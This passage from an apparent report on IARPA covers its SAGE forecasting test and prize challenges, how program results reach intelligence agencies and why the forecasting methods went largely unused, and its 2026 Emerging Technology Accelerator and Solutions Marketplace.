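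The main test of SAGE ran from April to November 2019, with 398 questions, such as what gasoline would cost in Nairobi that November. SAGE recruited 547 forecasters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts and, unlike ACE's volunteers, could win cash for accuracy. The program's testers gave 538 people from the same pool a separate website with no data charts or machine forecasts. IARPA required the machine forecasts to be automatic, so the researchers could fix bugs but could not tune a model to a question. The researchers sometimes had only a couple of hours' notice of a new source of data. Under these conditions, simple statistical models that extended past trends did better than elaborate ones.

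SAGE's best official entry had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the best control entry's 0.3398. When combining forecasts, it gave a machine forecast the same weight as forecasts from eight average people on questions with a clear series of past data, and from four people on the rest.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from people, though. The winning entry used the control group's forecasts as well as its own, so it had about twice as many forecasters as the control. Benjamin and colleagues later found that SAGE's way of weighting people, applied to the control group alone, would have produced 31% of the lead, mainly because it extremized less. Adding SAGE's own forecasters raised that to 97%, and including the machine forecasts in the final mix supplied the last 3%.

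The machines could also have helped indirectly, since about two-thirds of SAGE's forecasters could see machine forecasts on some questions. But the average SAGE forecaster did slightly worse than the average control forecaster, with or without access to these forecasts. Only the more skilled forecasters benefited from seeing them. Benjamin and colleagues are more hopeful about scale, since a machine can cover any number of questions and leave people free to work on those that need them. Scale seems the better argument for a hybrid system, at least with the statistical models of 2019.

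IARPA put similar questions to the public in its Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge, which it announced on January 16, 2018, according to Intelligence Community News. A second edition offered up to $250,000 in prizes. Entrants had to produce timely forecasts of elections, disease outbreaks and economic indicators, using human forecasts, their own data, their own models or any mix of these. IARPA's *Prize Challenges*, its list of contests as of December 2020, describes the second edition but gives no winners or scores.

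### How prize challenges work

A prize challenge is open to the public and pays for the best results, with no research contract in advance. Federal agencies commonly run such challenges under the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which Congress later amended. DARPA's *Bio Attribution Challenge* (2026), with $180,000 in prizes, is a recent example. Agencies may also run contests under other authorities, in which case reporting them to the White House is voluntary, according to *Prize competitions*, a guide from the General Services Administration. In its list of challenges, IARPA calls each one a "non-contractual competition" and names no statute.

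As director, Matheny was enthusiastic about prize challenges. In March 2017 he told Government Executive that IARPA had run four that year and that prizes ranged from $10,000 to $1 million. He also said that letting in a "hobbyist in pajamas" made the competition fairer. That July the agency announced two more challenges within four days, including Functional Map of the World, which involved satellite images.

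In the Activities in Extended Video challenge, entrants wrote AI software to search hours of video from places such as a parking lot for 18 kinds of activity, such as a person getting into a car. The software had to recognize and locate each activity. A contest like this needs hidden test data at least as much as a funded program does, because the organizers know little about the entrants and do not see how they work. Forecasting challenges don't need hidden test data, because the organizers can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

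IARPA has also used a prize to look for a way to evaluate lie-detection methods. Researchers have long disagreed about how accurate the polygraph is, and no standard method exists for comparing it with newer techniques. In 2019 the agency held a workshop for its Credibility Assessment Standardized Evaluation challenge, in which it asked the public to propose one.

### A prize or a program

Prizes cost little compared with IARPA's research programs. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*, Matheny put the cost of testing at around $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program. Testing takes about a quarter of the budget, which implies a total of about $10 million a year, so the whole prize fund of the second forecasting challenge would have paid for nine days of such a program. A challenge costs more than its prizes, however, because IARPA must also prepare data and score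 the entries, and entrants pay for their own research whether or not they win. Prizes are still a tiny part of federal research spending. CSET's *Federal Prize Competitions*, a brief from a Georgetown University research center, counts 814 contests between 2010 and 2020 with about $243 million in prizes, or roughly $300,000 each. Federal spending on research and development over the same period exceeded $1.3 trillion.

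Prize challenges are also open to more people. Only American organizations could lead a team in ACE, and they had to write a proposal of up to 30 pages and negotiate a contract. The prize challenges invited entrants from around the world and did not require a proposal or a contract.

In return, IARPA gives up most of its control over the work. ACE's manager could visit each team twice a year, ask for evidence of progress and end its funding. A prize sponsor sets the goal and the scoring rules, but entrants decide everything else, including whether to finish. The sponsor may also learn less about why the winner won. A leaderboard would have shown that the Good Judgment Project came first, but the project's experiments also showed which of its methods helped and by roughly how much.

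IARPA also receives different things from a research program and a prize challenge. Under the BAA, ACE's teams had to deliver their complete software, data and documentation at the start of the fourth year, in a form that IARPA could adjust. A prize sponsor gets what the contest rules require, and the winner has no duty to keep the software running. Prizes therefore suit problems that outsiders can work on with a computer and some data, and where a score measures most of what the agency wants. They are less suited to projects such as building a quantum computer, which few people would take on in the hope of winning a prize.

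IARPA seems to have stopped running prize challenges, or at least promoting them. PINS was the first entry on its list of challenges in December 2020, and apparently the newest. It asked for algorithms to work out the state of the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere, from recorded radio signals. In 2026 the menu on IARPA's website listed BAAs, requests for information, seedlings and events for proposers, but no challenges. IARPA's home page, *High-Risk High-Payoff Research*, doesn't mention any either. This is weak evidence that the challenges have ended for good, and DARPA's contest shows that federal agencies still use prizes. IARPA has since found another way to hear from people it doesn't usually work with, a year-long open call for new technology. Everglade's *IARPA Launches New Solutions Marketplace for Intelligence Community Innovation* gives August 1, 2026 as the expected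 opening date.

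## How results reach intelligence agencies, and the new contracts of 2026

A program has little practical effect until an intelligence agency adopts its result. IARPA starts preparing for this handover, called transition, before a program exists. According to Bonvillian, the agencies that might use the result take part in the manager's pitch, the review of proposals and the program reviews held every six months. In the second or third year, IARPA and an interested agency typically draw up a transition plan. A full-time chief of technology transition, backed by contractors, supports this work. The independent tests also help, because an agency can see how the software performs when its makers are not running it.

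Matheny told Government Executive in March 2017 that, as director, he visited the agencies and asked for their top five technology problems. He named two programs whose results had reached the agencies. Babel produced software that could adapt speech recognition to a new language within a week. Aladdin produced software that searched videos by content, so an analyst could find martyrdom videos that nobody had labeled.

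If no agency wants a result, there is often no commercial buyer either, since few companies share the agencies' needs. The intelligence agencies also lack the Pentagon's large industrial base and its many laboratories, which can turn a prototype into a product. But Google bought a face recognition tool that came out of IARPA's research, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative bought Meta, an AI tool that helps scholars find papers. Matheny called such sales good news but incidental.

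### The 70% success rate

In 2017, Matheny reported that 70% of the programs past their midpoint had achieved at least one transition to an intelligence agency. He thought this was too high, and that 50% would show that IARPA was choosing harder problems. His view is reasonable for an agency that exists to take risks, but the rate alone is a poor measure of ambition, because 50% could equally mean that IARPA had chosen its problems badly or neglected the agencies.

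It is also a generous measure. A program needs only one transition to count, apparently whether the agency uses the result every day or tries it once. The calculation excludes programs that IARPA cancels before their midpoint. The figure doesn't measure the value of the results, and there is no matching figure for research that agencies fund in other ways. It comes from IARPA's own director, with no sign of an outside check. Bonvillian later shortens it to a "70 percent rate of transitioning technologies into agencies", which sounds as if most of the technologies succeed, but the figure counts programs.

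IARPA does not seem to have published a later figure. Matheny told Government Executive that Congress was interested in the number of contracts, publications and transfers, which were not always what IARPA valued most. A drawback of counting transfers is that a manager can raise the count by handing over something small.

### What happened to the forecasting methods

ACE, the forecasting tournament, is a good test of whether intelligence agencies adopt IARPA's results, because the winning methods worked, were cheap to run, and addressed forecasting, a large part of intelligence analysts' work. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals about what happened to those methods and to the agencies' classified prediction market. They concluded that both had "negligible impact"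 on intelligence reporting.

The market opened in 2010 and drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who traded points instead of money. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the agencies, agreed to manage it but then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job. Nobody else took responsibility for it, and its funding ended in 2020. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had cited the market while it operated.

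The Good Judgment Project's methods fared little better. Its training module circulated among analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use pooled forecasts in a finished report, even though the pooling algorithm had produced a larger gain than the training. Circulating the module might have been enough for ACE to count as a success under the 70% measure.

Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' answers by the obstacle they cited. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees cited bureaucratic politics, 14 cited a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 12 cited ignorance of how accurate the methods were. Only two cited methods that were hard to use, and two cited methods that were opaque. Bureaucratic politics are an obstacle because a crowd forecast gives a senior specialist's opinion no extra weight, and a record of numerical forecasts gives managers a new way to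 criticize analysts.

These counts are rough. The researchers asked how to make future forecasting projects permanent, not why earlier ones had failed, and they counted an answer toward an obstacle if any one of the three saw a connection. Many of the interviewees also came from the researchers' own contacts in forecasting projects. The history of the market is firmer evidence, and it points to the simpler problem that no agency wanted to own the system.

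Some people with experience of these methods think the agencies had good reasons. mwstory, a former member of the Good Judgment Project, writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that most of the few organizations that tried such systems have abandoned them. Mandel doubted that researchers had shown the market to be more accurate than ordinary reports. Forecasts can also lack relevance, a problem that Samotin and colleagues discuss and that a better algorithm would not solve. A forecast needs a question with a clear answer and a deadline, while an official deciding on a policy may care more about why a government is unstable than about its exact chance of falling by June.

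Supporters reply that crowd forecasts can be used alongside ordinary analysis. *Intelligence After Next*, a paper by Stratman, Patel and Scannell from the research organization MITRE, urges the agencies to add a crowd forecasting platform to their tools. Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) recommends that the National Intelligence Council or its partners put such a platform in a central office such as ODNI. That would at least make one office responsible for the platform. The paper also recommends that they state probabilities as percentages and combine people's forecasts directly instead of running a market.

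Forecasting found some users elsewhere in government. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes how a State Department bureau used Good Judgment's tournaments. But in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, Ingber calls the American intelligence prediction market "now shuttered". Britain's version, Cosmic Bazaar, has also ended, while a Swedish site, Glimt, collects forecasts from the public on questions from Ukrainian officials.

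### The Emerging Technology Accelerator

In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced "ODNI 2.0", a plan to shrink IARPA's parent office by more than 40% by the end of that fiscal year. The announcement, from ODNI (2025), promises savings of over $700 million a year but does not mention IARPA, so it is unclear how much money or staff the agency lost. The effect on IARPA's contracting is easier to see. On April 29, 2026, IARPA released five AI programs under a new framework, the Emerging Technology Accelerator, and presented them as part of ODNI 2.0's push to deliver technology faster:

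- ARCADE: an assistant that reads technical documents and recommends components to circuit designers
- COSMIC: a system that merges satellite and aerial images with data such as weather and traffic, so that AI agents can answer questions about changes on the ground
- DECIPHER: software that finds slang, jargon and coded terms in many languages and suggests definitions
- LocUS: software that works out where someone recorded a video, image or sound clip
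- MOVES: software that helps doctors diagnose a few neurological movement disorders from imperfect video

Teams receive prototype other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules, and the Interior Department handles the contracting. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, lists three ways for a project to qualify. A project qualifies if a nonprofit research institution or a "non-traditional" contractor, roughly a firm that has not recently worked under the Pentagon's full accounting rules, plays a significant part. It also qualifies if all the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or non-traditional contractors, or if sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.

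Applicants first send a white paper, and IARPA invites the promising ones to submit a full proposal. Sweetspot's *A--DOI-ETA-FY26-30* (2026), a set of automated summaries of the solicitation files, describes multiple awards between fiscal years 2026 and 2030, with no maximum value and no fixed number of teams. Universities can qualify. Granted AI, a funding database, adds that an American organization must lead each team, though foreign partners may join. Organizations barred from IARPA's ordinary research contracts, such as federally funded research centers, may not apply here either.

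The programs are much shorter than IARPA's usual ones. Govly's *Emerging Technology Accelerator (ETA) Program* (2026) gives a range of 12 to 18 months, with continued funding dependent on performance. HIATUS, the program on identifying and hiding authorship, began in late 2022 with a planned length of 45 months in three phases, according to IARPA. The schedules for three of the new programs appear in IARPA's *ARCADE* (2025), IARPA's *LocUS (Location Using Sound)* (2025) and IARPA's *Commercial Observation for Spatio-temporal Monitoring for Indications of Change (COSMIC)* (2025), all drafts from before the release:

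| | ARCADE | LocUS | COSMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| Phases | two | one | one |
| First software due | month 5 | month 2 | month 3 |
| Independent tests | months 6 and 12 | every three months | every three months |
| Example of a target | none yet | 90% of answers within 250 meters | 95% accuracy on benchmark intelligence questions |

All three still use independent testing, with sequestered data. The targets can be demanding. When the search area is a continent, LocUS must place a clip within a circle of about a fifth of a square kilometer in under five minutes. The testers will strip out the metadata, the clip may come from indoors, and human experts are not allowed to help.

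But LocUS teams must deliver working software in the second month, which favors teams that already have some. The ARCADE and COSMIC drafts rule out proposals that only combine existing software, so IARPA still expects research but allows little time for it. A single-phase program also lacks the usual point at which IARPA drops the weakest team, though results come every three months, and poor ones would give IARPA grounds to stop paying.

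A short program leaves less time to correct a bad metric, and the ARCADE draft contains one. Its "quality adjusted throughput" is the average time needed to add a document, multiplied by the share of required fields that the software gets right. If two systems each take ten seconds per document, one that makes no mistakes scores 10 and one that gets half the fields wrong scores 5. If lower is better, as it is for time, the less accurate system gets the better score. Dividing by the share of correct fields instead would fix this. The metrics were still preliminary, but TrojAI's testers had years to notice such problems.

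IARPA also now plans earlier for agencies to take over the technology, because a program could end before a transition plan would have been due under the old schedule. ARCADE's applicants have to explain how their system could run on a closed network. Teams must hand over source code and train government staff to use the software. IARPA will share every team's test results with the other teams and with outside government agencies, and the program ends with a transition workshop in month 12. These steps don't guarantee that an agency will pay to keep the software running, and the prediction market failed to get that funding.

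### The Solutions Marketplace

IARPA's other new channel, the IARPA Solutions Marketplace, takes existing technology from companies, universities and other suppliers rather than funding new research. It opened to submissions on August 1, 2026. Washington Technology's *IARPA launches new acquisition marketplace* reports that suppliers pitch their technology in short videos. According to IARPA, expert assessors judge the submissions every 30 days, and government users could start searching the accepted ones in September. The topics include secure communications, the security of AI systems, biometric recognition, the automation of research administration, and anything else useful to the intelligence agencies.

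An agency that likes an accepted product can move toward a contract without starting a new competition, and several agencies can buy based on one submission. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) gives July 31, 2027 as the closing date. The Applied Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the marketplace and has built similar ones for the Pentagon, the first of which opened in November 2022. One of its executives told Washington Technology that probably more than 500 newcomers had submitted products since then. That shows the format attracts sellers, but the number of purchases would be a better measure of success.

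The accelerator keeps much more of IARPA's older method than the marketplace does:

| | Ordinary program | Accelerator | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing teams | several, with one goal | multiple awards, number open | sellers with different products |
| Independent tests | yes, often on sequestered data | yes, on sequestered data | assessors judge pitches |
| Time for research | usually three to five years | 12 to 18 months | none |
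| Role of agencies | advise from the pitch onward, then adopt | see test results, then adopt | search and buy |

### The case for speed, and what IARPA may lose

IARPA justifies the accelerator by arguing that the agencies have urgent needs and that private companies already have much of the technology. The agency promoted what it called "lean, agile programs" at a January 2026 event for potential applicants, which drew more than 550 registrants according to IARPA (2026). Prototype agreements are supposed to speed up awards and attract firms that avoid government work.

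The pace of AI research supports this argument, since a 45-month plan for an AI assistant could easily be obsolete by its second phase. TrojAI had to expand from image classifiers to large language models before it ended. The ARCADE and COSMIC drafts both call for systems in which the government can swap in newer AI models, which is sensible even for programs this short.

The argument is weaker for other fields. ODNI created IARPA because agencies with urgent problems tend to neglect long-term research, and a quantum computer will not be built in 18 months. HigherGov's *Doi-Eta-Fy26-30* (2026) repeats IARPA's traditional phrase, "high-risk, high-payoff research", in its summary of the accelerator. The phrase describes LocUS better than it describes a search tool for circuit components. MOVES has longer-term aims than its schedule suggests, since IARPA describes it as a first test of whether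 software could assess the health of individuals and populations from open-source data.

Criticism of the new contracts themselves is hard to find. The Sociable's *US spy tech agency IARPA ‘DECIPHER’ program* (2026) criticizes the technology instead, warning that agencies could one day use DECIPHER and LocUS on people inside the United States. The article gives no evidence of such a plan, but the concern has some basis because the LocUS draft lists law enforcement among the intended uses. The same draft excludes methods that identify people by face or voice.

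IARPA does not seem to have resumed issuing ordinary BAAs. When it updated its *R&D Opportunities* (2026) list on May 6, the accelerator was the only entry. By late June, IARPA's *DECIPHER* (2026) listed the accelerator solicitation as closed, and the marketplace page later offered only the marketplace. IARPA may be preparing unannounced BAAs, and older programs such as BENGAL continue under the old rules. But the accelerator's announcement covers awards through fiscal year 2030, which would apparently let IARPA add short programs without issuing a BAA for each.
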